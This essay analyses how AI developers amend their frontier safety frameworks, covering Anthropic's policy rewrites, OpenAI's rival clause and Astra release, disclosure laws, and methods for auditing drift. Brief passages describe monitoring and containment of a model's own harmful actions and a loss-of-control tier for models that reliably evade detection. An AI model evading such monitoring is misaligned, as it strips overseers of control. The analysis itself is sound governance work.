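In Anthropic's favour, it recorded the change, gave its reasons, and applied the ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution before it had determined that Opus 4 needed them. But it does not appear to have said whether its security on 22 May would have met the earlier wording. The amendment spared Anthropic a delay or an admission that it was breaking its own policy only if its security would have fallen short of that wording.

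Anthropic could have left the footnote unchanged and published a temporary exception stating which insiders its defences did not yet cover and when they would. It could still have released Opus 4 on the same day, and readers would have known about the gap.

### The end of the unilateral pause

Anthropic's rewrite of 24 February 2026 was much larger, because it ended the company's commitment to pause if its safeguards fell short, even if other developers did not pause. A footnote had already qualified that commitment by allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections.

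Version 3.0 separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and put many of the most demanding safeguards in the second group. The company still expected to delay development in some circumstances, mainly if it was leading the field and judged the risk of catastrophe to be significant. A developer in second place would not meet that condition, so it could continue without its old safeguards.

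The rewrite came two weeks after Anthropic's close call over whether Claude Opus 4.6 had reached the entry-level research threshold. It kept the main response to that threshold, so it freed Opus 4.6 from little, although the timing looks bad. The pause would have mattered more for later models, which would have needed safeguards that Anthropic thought one company might be unable to build alone. Anthropic was therefore amending ahead of a group of models it could see coming, not a single release. This is better than an eight-day gap, though the company already knew how the rule would affect those models.

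### OpenAI's exception for rivals

OpenAI added its clause about rivals on 15 April 2025, when it believed that its most advanced models, even without safeguards, were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Its models approached the High threshold for biology about two months later. The company could foresee reaching that threshold, but it did not know which rival might trigger the clause, or when.

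OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), says the company may adjust its requirements if a rival "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". The clause in the framework is broader and covers a rival that might "develop or release" such a system, so an unreleased model could arguably be enough. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" what the rival has done. It can then change only the safeguards for that area of risk, and it must share information to support its claim that its safeguards remain stronger than the rival's.

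Suppose safeguards could be rated from 0 to 10. OpenAI's are rated 8, and a rival releases a comparable model with safeguards rated 3. If the other conditions are met, OpenAI can drop to 4. A careful competitor with the same clause could also drop to 4, but neither could use the other's move to go below 3. The clause therefore does not set off an endless race between careful companies, but it ties all of them to the least careful one. A new company releasing a model with safeguards rated 1 would lower the minimum again.

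*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) collected reactions at the time. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, thought the clause signaled a race to the bottom. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology warned of a "troubling trend" if companies downgraded particular risks just as AI systems were getting close to posing them.

The condition that overall risk must not meaningfully increase is weaker than it sounds. Once one dangerous model is available without safeguards, a second adds less risk than it would have on its own, so the condition is easiest to meet when risk is already highest. The condition makes some sense, since a safeguard achieves little if attackers can switch to another company's model. But the other company might withdraw or fix its model a month later, and the clause does not require OpenAI to restore its safeguards if that happens.

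OpenAI may not need the clause to take rivals' conduct into account. When its Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other things, the "baseline risk from other deployments", including public evidence of how well rivals protect their models. None of the clause's conditions apply to this ordinary assessment, so a rival's weak protections could help a model pass without OpenAI acknowledging it publicly. A better rule would apply the same conditions whenever a rival's conduct changes the verdict.

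### Which rules governed Astra

In the April 2025 text, OpenAI wrote that it had no models at the Critical level and that "we expect to further update this Preparedness Framework" before it had one. It reached that level the following year, before making the update.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 August 2026 | OpenAI announces that it cannot rule out that Astra is at the Critical level for cyberattacks |
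| 18 August | OpenAI says it will "evolve" its framework |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts a large training run that it had held back for future versions of Astra |
| 1 September | OpenAI concludes that Astra is at the Critical level and that its safeguards are sufficient for release |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases Astra |
| 28 September | OpenAI says it is working on a framework for safety documentation during training |

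OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said the company needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the existing framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that OpenAI was doing the rewrite because models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds in a document that mostly dated from 2023.

OpenAI released Astra under the old version of its Preparedness Framework, from April 2025. The 1 September post repeats that version's two tests for the Critical level and links to its announcement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, also refers to the "current Preparedness Framework".

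The rewrite does not appear to have been published by early December 2026. OpenAI's 28 September post, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, said the company was still working on a framework to "codify these practices", which may or may not be the same project. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes the company's safeguards from training to deployment, but it is not a new version of the rules.

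OpenAI deserves credit for keeping the old wording of its Critical threshold and finding that Astra met it. It could have read "hardened" more strictly or rushed out a new definition.

OpenAI had much more freedom over the response, because the framework required a halt only until the company had specified safeguards for Critical models. OpenAI specified them in August, while Astra awaited release. It required the safeguards to stop attackers from misusing Astra and to detect and contain harmful actions by Astra itself, then judged that they met these requirements. OpenAI did not amend the framework, but it wrote the most important part of the rule for Astra in the weeks before the model's release.

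On a literal reading, the required halt may have lasted no time, because OpenAI announced on the same day that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were good enough. In practice the company was stricter, since it had paused some work on Astra from 7 August.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an early commentary on the 2025 text, pointed out that the sections on safeguards generally gave no level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". OpenAI is supposed to choose an "efficacy threshold" for each safeguard, but it does not have to publish it. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, and Astra has other layers of protection, but OpenAI did not say in the announcement what refusal rate would have been too low.

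### New biology tests for the same model

OpenAI also retired two of its three tests for the Critical level in biology and added three new ones in the report that cleared Astra. OpenAI said it had been working on the replacements before it began testing Astra, which makes it less likely that it chose them to suit the model. It also published Astra's results on the retired tests one last time.

| Test | Status | Level that would suggest Critical | Astra's reported result |
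|---|---|---|---|
| Packaging of a virus used in gene therapy | Kept | 0.600 | 0.528 |
| Effects of mutations on a human protein | New | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Coronavirus entry into cells | New | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Joint evolution of bacterial viruses and their hosts (lower is better) | New | 9.40 | 12.58 |
| Choosing proteins that bind to a target | Retired | 30% | 0.0% |
| Designing DNA that binds to a protein | Retired | 90% | 11.27% |

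Astra was below the Critical level on every test, so changing the tests did not change the verdict. Publishing both sets of results is what a developer should do when it has to replace a test shortly before a release.

The agreement is weaker than it looks, however. In the protein-binding test, Astra had to pick which of five proteins binds to a target. Random guessing should have been right about a fifth of the time, so a score of zero may reflect how the test worked more than Astra's knowledge of biology. OpenAI also called the limits on the new tests preliminary. It based them partly on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it expects to change them. If it raises a limit after a later model comes close to it, it should report that model's result under both the old and new limits.

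### The argument over revisable commitments

Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of version 3.0 at Anthropic, defended the rewrite on the day it appeared. He thought some of the old requirements had been distorting the company's safety work. Any detailed rule carries this risk, because staff have to spend their time on whatever it requires, even if they come to believe another problem matters more. He had been pressing for the change for about a year, which is some evidence that it was not a reaction to one model.

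Karnofsky also pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise its policy, and had warned that it might do so if rivals did not make similar commitments. He accepted that the company was partly responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause. His point is correct, but it makes the revision procedure much more important. If a company can change a promise, outsiders can rely on that promise only as far as they can rely on the people and rules that control the changes.

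GovAI's commentary on version 3.0 offered a related defence, that it is better for a company to be honest about the limits of what it will do than to keep a commitment on paper that it will not honour. Regulators may hold off on passing a law because they think a company has already promised to stop, so they are better off knowing if the promise is empty. The argument is weaker when the company discovers its limits late. By then it may have spent years using the stronger promise to attract staff and public trust, and it keeps those benefits after withdrawing the promise.

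Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, demanded much stronger grounds for an amendment when an event is pending. There is a simple statistical reason for this. Suppose developers make twelve amendments that loosen a standard over several years, ten for good reasons and two to let a particular model through. If the good ones are spread evenly, perhaps one falls in the month before a release decision, while both of the self-serving ones do. The chance that an amendment is self-serving is one in six if we know nothing about its timing, but two in three if we know it was made in that last month.

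Defenders could reply that good amendments also cluster near release decisions, because that is when developers find the faults in their rules. If five of the ten good amendments fall in that month, the chance that a late amendment is self-serving drops to two in seven, or about 29%, which is still well above one in six. Mowshowitz is therefore probably right even on assumptions that favour the developers, though how much higher the bar should be depends on how often they actually discover faults at the last moment.

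A developer can strengthen its case with evidence from before the event. A memo from six months earlier that criticised the old footnote would be far more persuasive than an explanation written in the week of the release.

### Anthropic's release pause in November 2026

Anthropic's release pause in late November 2026 gives some support to the defenders of version 3.0. The company paused even though, nine months earlier, it had dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally.

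The last step was therefore almost certainly a matter of judgement, though written thresholds may have helped bring it about. Earlier that month, Anthropic had announced that it had met its threshold for automated research, which it could only find by measuring its own progress. A company with no threshold might have had no reason to measure its progress or tell investors the result.

OpenAI's pauses in August are easier to separate into the two kinds. After the breach at Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. It was responding to an incident, not to a capability threshold. The written threshold clearly did make a difference when OpenAI decided on 7 August that Astra might be at the Critical level. The company added monitoring for all of the model's work with software tools, where previously it had required this only for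 training and evaluation.

Developers can use judgement to respond to dangers that nobody wrote down, which is a good reason to leave room for it. But a developer that pauses voluntarily can resume whenever it chooses, and outsiders have no earlier promise against which to check the decision. A pause in releases also leaves the company free to use its strongest models internally, where they could do the most to speed up AI research. Anthropic could make its pause a more useful precedent by publishing what evidence would end it, before it has that evidence.

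The old commitment was meant for a time when the company's leaders wanted to continue but the safeguards were not ready. In November they chose to stop, so this one pause does not show that thresholds are unnecessary.

### Testing the remedies

A notice period would make a developer publish any loosening of a standard before it took effect. If Anthropic had needed to give 30 days' notice in May 2025, the old security standard would still have applied when it released Opus 4. Thirty days would also have been just long enough for Astra, which came out 27 days after OpenAI first said the model might be Critical. But developers can estimate a model's abilities even earlier, from partly trained versions, so 90 days would be safer. Tightening a standard should need no notice, since a delay would only leave a known gap open.

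A developer could get around a notice period by publishing exceptions years in advance, in case it ever needs them. OpenAI's rival clause is arguably an example. An early exception is still better than a late amendment, because critics have time to object before anyone knows which model will benefit.

Requiring stricter approval for loosening a standard than for tightening one would have made the largest difference to version 3.0. For example, a board might approve a tightening by a simple majority but require two-thirds for a loosening. Anthropic removed the pause in the same package that added new risk reports and more outside review, so a director who liked the package as a whole had to accept its weakest part. Under a stricter rule, the board would vote on the pause separately.

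This remedy can also discourage improvements. OpenAI might leave its expensive new monitoring requirement out of the framework if removing it later would take a two-thirds vote. Developers should therefore be able to adopt a tighter rule for a fixed period, such as a year, after which it lapses unless the board renews it. Letting the rule lapse on the date announced at the start would not count as loosening.

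Requiring approval from people without a stake would address the conflict of interest more directly. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members hold no shares in the company, is a possible candidate. If the Trust had been able to veto amendments that loosen the standard, it could have asked in May 2025 whether the company's security met the old footnote. But outsiders depend on the developer for information, and they may refuse sensible changes because a delay doesn't hurt them. Limiting their veto to loosening amendments would reduce the second problem, because the developer could still correct errors and add protections without their approval.

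Applying a looser rule only to later models removes most of the reason to amend in a hurry. Under that approach, Anthropic could still have narrowed its security standard on 14 May, but Opus 4 would have stayed under the earlier text. OpenAI has in effect taken this approach with Astra so far, though without promising to, by releasing it under the old framework while working on the new one.

The developer has to define "later" carefully. OpenAI was already training future versions of Astra in August 2026, so a rule that applied to the next model with a new name could have taken effect within weeks. A better definition would cover only models whose training began after the developer published the amendment. Further training of an existing model should not count as a new start.

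Among the three developers whose frameworks matter most here, none appears to have adopted any of these remedies in full:

| Remedy | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice period | Version 2 of the policy promised publication before a change took effect, but set no minimum time | None stated | None stated |
| Stricter approval for loosening | None stated; the Board approves all changes | Extra conditions after a rival's release, but no stricter approval | None stated |
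| Approval by people without a stake | The Trust is consulted but has no veto | The Board can reverse a change, but its approval is not needed first | Unnamed governance bodies review changes |
| Looser rule for later models only | None stated | None stated | None stated |

If a developer adopted only one remedy, it should probably be the last. It places little burden on the developer and does not depend on finding wise outsiders. A developer that sincerely believes its old rule is too strict loses the benefit of a looser one for only one generation of models. A 90-day notice period would add some protection against a developer that starts training its next model the day after it publishes an amendment.

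Occasionally the old rule will give the wrong result for the model at hand. Suppose that Model B solves 55 of the 100 cyber tasks, five more than the trigger, and the developer then finds that ten of those 55 tasks gave credit for wrong answers. The developer should keep the trigger at 50, repair the ten tasks and run them again. Raising the trigger to 60 instead would loosen the standard for every later model, including those tested on the repaired tasks. If the developer cannot repair and rerun the tasks before the release, its board can grant a public exception for Model B alone, with the evidence and an expiry date.

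## Publishing a change and meeting legal duties

Outsiders can object to an amendment only if they know about it. If a developer posts a new version without explanation, outsiders have to compare two long documents line by line. A summary alone may leave out the most important change.

### What a change notice should contain

Suppose the hypothetical developer replaces its 100 cyber tasks with harder ones and converts the trigger from 50 to 33. Its notice could contain:

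- **Version and dates.** Version 2.0 replaces version 1.3. The board approved it on 1 March, the developer published it on 2 March, and it takes effect on 1 June.
- **Redline.** A link leads to a copy that marks every edit, including edits to the scoring rules.
- **Reason.** The old tasks no longer resemble the attacks that companies face.
- **Evidence.** Ten models took both suites. The best estimate of the equivalent trigger is 33, but it could plausibly be anywhere from 30 to 37.
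- **Direction.** The change is neutral on the best estimate. If the true equivalent is 30, the new trigger is three tasks too lenient.
- **Earlier results.** Model A's score of 46 converts to 30, which is too close to the trigger to rely on. The developer will retest the model within 90 days.

The redline and the written summary are both necessary. A redline shows every edit, but a reader may not realise that a small one would change the verdict on a model. A summary can explain this, but its author chooses what to include.

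The separate dates matter because a rule can be in force before anyone outside the company sees it. Anthropic released an updated policy on reporting noncompliance to its staff in February 2026 and published it on 24 March.

Stating whether a change loosens or tightens the acceptance criteria gives critics a specific claim to test. The people who want a change can always call it neutral, but a developer will find a false label harder to defend than having said nothing.

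### What the three developers publish

Anthropic keeps the fullest record. It links every version of its policy from one page and provides redlines for at least five of the nine. In May 2026, the page had no redlines for versions 2.0 and 3.0, the two largest revisions. The changelog entry for version 3.0 describes it only as a comprehensive rewrite and links to an announcement.

A redline of a complete rewrite would not help much because nearly everything would be crossed out. Anthropic could instead have published a table showing whether each old commitment was kept, weakened, moved or dropped. Readers could then have seen in a single row that the commitment to pause unilaterally had ended.

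Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December 2026, but version 3.4, in effect since 8 July, was still the current policy. The page also carries notices about related documents, such as the company's safety roadmap, so a new date at the top doesn't necessarily mean the policy has changed.

In the changelog for version 3.4, Anthropic lists five changes and gives reasons for most of them. It doesn't label their direction, so the labels below are a judgement based on the text:

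| Change in version 3.4 | Direction |
|---|---|
| A revised threshold for automated research | Looser |
| Anthropic must share unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees, where it previously had to share them with all staff who had regular clearance | Looser |
| A risk report can describe the company as it was up to 30 days before publication | Slightly looser |
| Anthropic must disclose, in general terms, when it has redacted the public version of a report | Tighter |
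| Outside reviewers can each review different sections, as long as someone reviews every section | Looser, if the old text required one reviewer to read everything |

The second change is a loosening, since it reduces the number of employees who could spot a mistake in the full report. Anthropic says it made the change because some of the information is highly sensitive and the company is growing. The trade-off is reasonable, and other staff still get a lightly redacted version.

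Anthropic calls the fifth change a clarification, but if no reviewer sees the whole report, nobody outside the company may notice that a weakness in one section undermines an argument in another. For the fourth change, Anthropic added that its previous risk report already met the new rule. Every entry should include this kind of statement about earlier results.

Google links to all three earlier versions of its framework but itemises changes only for version 3.1, where it lists six and gives almost no reasons. One entry reads "Included more detail on our risk management process", which could describe anything from a helpful example to a weaker test. Google does not appear to publish marked-up versions showing what changed, so readers have to compare the versions themselves.

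OpenAI's April 2025 change log has more explanation than Google's, but OpenAI presented it as a list of "key changes", so the company decided which changes were important enough to mention.

### Changes missing from the record

In the 2023 version of its framework, OpenAI promised to test "fine-tuned versions designed for the particular misuse vector", meaning copies of a model trained to be good at a dangerous task. The 2025 version calls for testing a copy that almost never refuses requests, and mentions fine-tuning only as an example of what OpenAI should do if it plans to release a model's weights.

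Fortune (2025) reported that Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, complained that the company had dropped this requirement and was "quietly reducing" its commitments. Adler was still happy with the update overall and noted that OpenAI was not strictly required to make it.

The change log's entry on elicitation would not have alerted anyone to this. OpenAI wrote that it was providing "more detail" on its approach and would consider a range of techniques. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi warned readers not to rely on the change log because it was incomplete.

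The missing test could change whether a model triggers stronger safeguards. Suppose Model A solves 46 cyber tasks when it refuses nothing, but 52 after extra training on similar tasks. It would trigger the safeguards under the old rule but not under the new one. OpenAI's narrower rule makes some sense, because most attackers can't retrain a model unless they have its weights or the developer offers retraining as a service. But someone who stole the weights could retrain it, and a good change notice would have explained why OpenAI was willing to accept that risk.

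According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI had never kept its promise to test fine-tuned versions. If so, the revision loosened the text without changing the company's practice. The commentary makes the same criticism of a 2023 promise to have independent third parties audit test results. Under the 2025 text, outside evaluation happens only if OpenAI decides that a release warrants it, which the commentary calls "weaker but more honest". Recording in the change log that OpenAI had not been doing either would have been more honest still.

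OpenAI does not appear to have answered Adler's point directly. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* quotes a spokesperson as saying that "our safety practices continue to be really rigorous", but the question was about a Financial Times report that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days.

A complete change log would also help a developer's own staff. A former OpenAI employee told Obsolete that information about safety procedures was so siloed that "I could never really tell what we had promised".

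Anthropic also dropped a commitment without mentioning it in a public notice, though it recorded the change elsewhere. It had promised to define the tests for its next level of safeguards by the time it developed models that needed the current level. In March 2025, it dropped this promise because its thresholds did not fit neatly into levels, and committed instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

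The changelog inside the policy records both the old promise and the new one, but the notice on Anthropic's website mentions only the new one and describes the revision as "minor updates". Someone who read only the notice would have thought Anthropic had added a commitment and given up nothing. The simplest remedy is to publish the same list of changes in both places.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53 requires some of this disclosure. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), the law's framework rules apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers must review and update their frameworks at least once a year. If they make a "material modification", they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

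The publication deadline comes after the change, so a developer can release a model under a looser rule before publishing that rule. If SB 53 had applied in May 2025, Anthropic could have waited until 13 June to publish its narrower security standard, about three weeks after releasing Claude Opus 4. The law does not appear to define "material", so the developer makes the first judgement about whether it has to publish a change.

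California cannot refuse a weaker version of a developer's standards because the state does not set the level of risk developers may accept. Developers must explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, but according to a California Assembly committee analysis (2025), the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures".

Once a developer has published its framework, the law requires the developer to comply with it. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the developer also must not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance. Reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, lists civil penalties for violations.

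As a result, a developer that breaks its own framework may face a penalty, but one that first loosens the framework, then follows the new text and publishes a justification on time, probably will not. The law requires a justification but sets no standard for its quality.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign it must assess their frameworks at least once a year. For every update, they must write a changelog that states the version number, the date, and how and why the framework changed. Within five business days, they must also give the updated text to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

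The AI Office does not approve updates in advance either. But it has more power than California, because the Act requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks even if their own frameworks do not. If a weaker framework left a model too dangerous, the Commission could order the provider to reduce the risk or to restrict or withdraw the model.

Under the European system, the public may see less than the regulator does. OpenAI describes its Frontier Governance Framework as the "publicly available summary" of the framework it uses for the Code. Outsiders can compare versions of the summary, but only the AI Office can check whether it leaves out a change to the full text.

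New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. GovAI lists it with California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act among the laws that built on companies' frameworks. New York amended the Act to follow SB 53 closely, and its duties to review a framework and publish material changes appear to be much the same. The Act does not appear to let the state veto a company's changes to its framework, so New York will probably learn of a weaker version without being able to refuse it.

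### Why OpenAI has two frameworks

OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework, which covers its legal duties, on 28 May 2026. It kept the older Preparedness Framework, which includes practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic also has a separate framework for complying with SB 53, a law that Google cites in its own framework.

A developer has good reason to keep its ambitious goals separate from its legal framework. It must comply with whatever it publishes as that framework, so its lawyers will probably be reluctant to include an ambitious goal that it might miss. A separate document lets the company aim higher, but regulators are then least able to enforce its most ambitious promises.

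Axios described the Preparedness Framework as OpenAI's main security document, but OpenAI has designated the newer document as its framework under California law. If the company loosened only the Preparedness Framework, the 30-day rule arguably would not apply. SB 53 would still restrict false statements about how the company manages catastrophic risks.

The two documents already differ in what they cover:

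| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident |
| Manipulation | Not a tracked risk | Covered, but with no defined levels |
| Models | Any release that could plausibly reach a threshold, whatever computing power it used | Models covered by the California and EU laws |
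| Before release | Safeguards during development for Critical models | Internal use covered only in some cases, for risks from models that get around oversight |

An attack that killed 500 people would count as catastrophic under the newer document but not as "severe harm" under the older one. OpenAI also removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework in April 2025, then included harmful manipulation in its legal document 13 months later. It calls its work on this risk "exploratory", has set no threshold for it, and expects to rely mainly on monitoring after release.

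The last row of the table matters most for a model like Astra because the rule that calls for safeguards during development is in the voluntary document.

The frameworks also measure AI research ability differently. In the Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the High level if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as a very capable mid-career engineer assisting each of them would. The closest level in the newer document, Tier 2 for loss of control, also describes a model that can reliably evade detection. An excellent research assistant that was easy to monitor could therefore be High in the Preparedness Framework but below Tier 2 in the newer document.

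The law's definitions could also diverge from OpenAI's over time. According to the California Assembly, SB 53 does not count the risk from information a model provides if a similar version is already public from a source other than an AI model. If someone posted instructions for a weapon online in 2027, a model that repeated them might add no risk under California's definition, but it would still give a novice more help than the tools of 2021, OpenAI's baseline for biology.

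Even identical definitions can diverge if only one is amended. OpenAI's definition of Tier 3 for cyberattacks is almost the same as its definition of Critical in the Preparedness Framework, which the company is rewriting. If it changed "many hardened real-world critical systems" to "most" in the Framework alone, a model could be at Tier 3 without being Critical. OpenAI has promised to keep the newer document, which defines Tier 3, up to date with its policies, but that promise doesn't include a deadline for aligning the two definitions or specify which wording should prevail.

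OpenAI could deal with most of these differences by reporting each model's level under both documents and applying the stricter response. When it changes one document, it should say in the notice whether the other will change too, and why. It could also promise to publish a justification for every material change to the Preparedness Framework within 30 days, as though SB 53 applied. This would add little work, because OpenAI already has to do the same for the newer document.

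## Auditing for drift across many versions

A developer can approve and publish every amendment properly and still end up with a much looser standard, because people usually compare each new version only with the one before it. Suppose the developer revises its cyber standard seven times, and under each revision one more of its 20 past models would no longer need stronger safeguards. The board sees one reversal at a time, each with a sensible explanation, and never sees that seven of its 20 decisions would now be different.

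Anthropic's exception for competitors grew in a similar way. According to GovAI, the 2023 policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The 2024 version let it do so if a rival had reached or was near a threshold without equivalent safeguards. In 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally.

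GovAI was less worried about the 2026 change partly because the old commitment to pause had "always been conditional". That describes the 2024 text fairly, but the exception in the 2023 text was so narrow that it might never have applied. Anthropic explained the 2026 change at length, so that step was not drift, but readers need to start from the 2023 text to see how much the exception has changed.

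Anthropic's rules for risk reports also require a comparison only with the previous report. Anthropic promises to describe noteworthy changes to its safeguards since that report, and to try to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase risk. A change that increases risk by 5% may not seem significant, but ten such changes compound to a 63% increase.

### Fixed points of comparison

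An auditor can avoid this problem by always comparing each new version of the standard with the first. But first versions are often crude, as when Anthropic's 2023 policy used placeholder tasks, and moving away from a crude rule may be an improvement. The auditor should therefore also keep a frozen set of cases, like the list a developer needs for classifying a single change. These cases stay useful even after a complete rewrite leaves few of the original sentences to compare.

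The auditor should compare each version with the original starting point, even after the board approves amendments, and record the board's reason beside each difference. If the comparison restarted at every approved amendment, a trigger that rose from 50 to 60 in five steps of two would never appear to have risen by more than two.

Adding up the changes between consecutive versions is no substitute for comparing the latest version with the first. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) traced individual commitments through 12 pairs of consecutive framework versions from seven developers. Across xAI's four revisions between February 2025 and June 2026, Zhu counted 43 cases in which the company weakened, removed or relocated a commitment and 23 in which it strengthened one. These totals suggest that the framework became looser, but they can't show how the latest text differs from the first, because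 a commitment that xAI weakened and later restored would count once in each direction, and one that it weakened three times would count three times.

### Running the audit

The developer has to start collecting evidence long before the audit. For each decision, it should archive the verdict, the reasons for it, the full test report and a copy of the standard then in force. It needs the copy because a version number is not enough to identify the text. Zhu found nine framework files that developers had replaced without changing the version label. Most of the differences were trivial, but Meta's new file narrowed its framework's scope from models that match or exceed the frontier to only those that exceed it.

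The archive needs a good mix of verdicts. A decision to clear a model can only reverse towards strictness, and a decision that a model needs safeguards can only reverse towards leniency. If 15 of 20 archived models needed safeguards and seven decisions reversed at random, all seven reversals would be towards leniency about 8% of the time. With ten of each verdict, this would happen only about 0.2% of the time.

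The next step is a back-test. A reviewer who took no part in the original decisions should decide each case under both the original text and the current one, without knowing what the developer decided. The decision under the original text is a control. If the reviewer cannot reproduce the original verdict from the original text and evidence, the disagreement may come from the reviewer's judgement or from a missing record, and the auditor should report that case separately.

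Some old models will have no results on the current test suite. The auditor can convert their old scores, but each conversion between versions adds error. If the converted score's margin of error includes the current trigger, the right verdict is "undetermined".

The auditor then counts the reversals in each direction and asks the developer to explain each one. A good explanation identifies the amendment that caused the reversal, who approved it and what evidence they had. If no such amendment exists, the reversal is drift. The auditor should work from the texts rather than the developer's list of changes, because such lists tend to leave out unfavorable changes. By Zhu's stricter measure, developers' accounts did not identify 70% of weakened commitments and 52% of strengthened ones.

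### Seven reversals out of 20

Suppose the developer archived 20 decisions, ten of which required safeguards. Under the current text, seven of those ten would no longer require them, and the other 13 decisions would stay the same.

A sign test gives the probability that all seven reversals would go the same way if each were equally likely to be lenient or strict. It leaves out the 13 unchanged verdicts. The probability that all seven are lenient is (1/2)⁷, or 1 in 128. The probability that all seven are strict is the same, so the total is 1 in 64, or about 0.016.

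If an auditor had checked each revision separately and found one reversal each time, the same test would have given a p-value of 1, the least surprising result possible. Even five reversals in the same direction give 0.063, so an audit with only a few reversals cannot provide strong statistical evidence of drift.

The result of 0.016 is good evidence that the standard has moved in one direction. It is not evidence that anyone intended this, or that the changes were wrong, because a justified correction also reverses decisions. The developer's explanations might look like this:

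| Cause | Lenient reversals | Explanation on record |
|---|---|---|
| The developer repaired tasks that gave credit for wrong answers | 3 | Yes, with results before and after the repair |
| The board raised the trigger | 2 | Yes, with a reason that critics can dispute |
| An editor changed "ten attempts" to "up to ten attempts" | 2 | None |

The three reversals from the repaired tasks are corrections. The two from the higher trigger loosened the standard, but openly. Only the last two are drift, and the developer should restore the old wording and retest both models.

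The table also weakens the statistical argument, because the sign test assumes that the reversals are independent, but three edits caused all seven. Three edits in the same direction give a p-value of 0.25. Zhu faced a similar problem, because changes made in the same revision are related, and compared kinds of changelog using a test that treats each revision as a unit.

A developer should therefore not treat 0.05 as a pass mark. One unexplained reversal that exempts a dangerous model from safeguards matters more than any p-value. A pass mark would also be easy to manipulate. If the developer tightened a rule so that one harmless old model now needed safeguards, the count would become seven to one and the p-value would rise to 0.07, even though the standard would be just as loose for dangerous models.

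### Scores from outside

Outsiders rarely have access to a developer's past decisions, so they score the published texts. Zhu found that 230 of 306 material changes to existing commitments, or 75%, weakened them, removed them or moved them to a less binding place. This figure leaves out 173 new commitments. If every new commitment counted as a strengthening, the share would fall to about 48%.

SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates how AI companies manage risk, lowered its rating of Anthropic after the company revised its policy in October 2024. Zhu counted 47 commitments weakened, removed or relocated in the same revision, ten strengthened and 22 added, which supports the lower rating.

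Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI later scored twelve frameworks in more detail in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They scored each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 weighted criteria, based mainly on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, OpenAI had 33%, Google DeepMind had 20%, and Cohere came last with 8%. Anthropic's score is for version 2.2, so it does not reflect the end of the unilateral pause.

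Google DeepMind and xAI revised their frameworks during the study, and the researchers lowered several of the companies' scores as a result. In version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, the first threshold for AI research covered a model that "can or has been used" to accelerate progress substantially, for example to twice the rate of 2020–2024. In version 3.0, it covered a model that "has been used" to accelerate progress substantially compared with "historical rates".

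An assessor could now decide that 1.5 times was substantial, so removing the figure did not necessarily raise the threshold. But removing "can" did loosen it, because a model that could double the pace of research would have reached the old threshold before anyone used it for that purpose. In a back-test, such a model would count as a lenient reversal.

Scores like these can show that a commitment has become vaguer, but they are poor at detecting gradual changes to a number. Stelling and colleagues say they assessed whether frameworks describe the right processes, not how good those processes are. If the hypothetical developer raised its trigger from 50 tasks to 60, the trigger would still be clearly defined and the score would probably stay the same. An overall score also makes changes on individual criteria hard to see. If all 65 criteria had equal weight, a fall from 50% to 25% on one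 would lower the total by only about 0.4 percentage points.

The scorers' own criteria can drift too. In 2024, SaferAI assessed all of a company's public documents, including research papers, while in 2025 it assessed only the frameworks. This made the comparison between companies fairer, but a company's rating could have fallen between the two studies even if its framework had stayed the same.

A change of criteria can have a larger effect than a real revision. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21%, while AI Lab Watch, another project that rates AI companies, gave it 5%. Both gave Google DeepMind 20%.

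Zhu's results also changed while the frameworks stayed the same. By the more lenient measure, the share of changes that developers had failed to disclose fell from 53% to 30% after Zhu re-examined disputed cases and had AI models code them again. By the stricter measure, it fell only from 67% to 64%. Zhu was the only human coder, and the AI coders were all versions of Claude, which Anthropic makes. Zhu published the coding sheets, so others can repeat the work.

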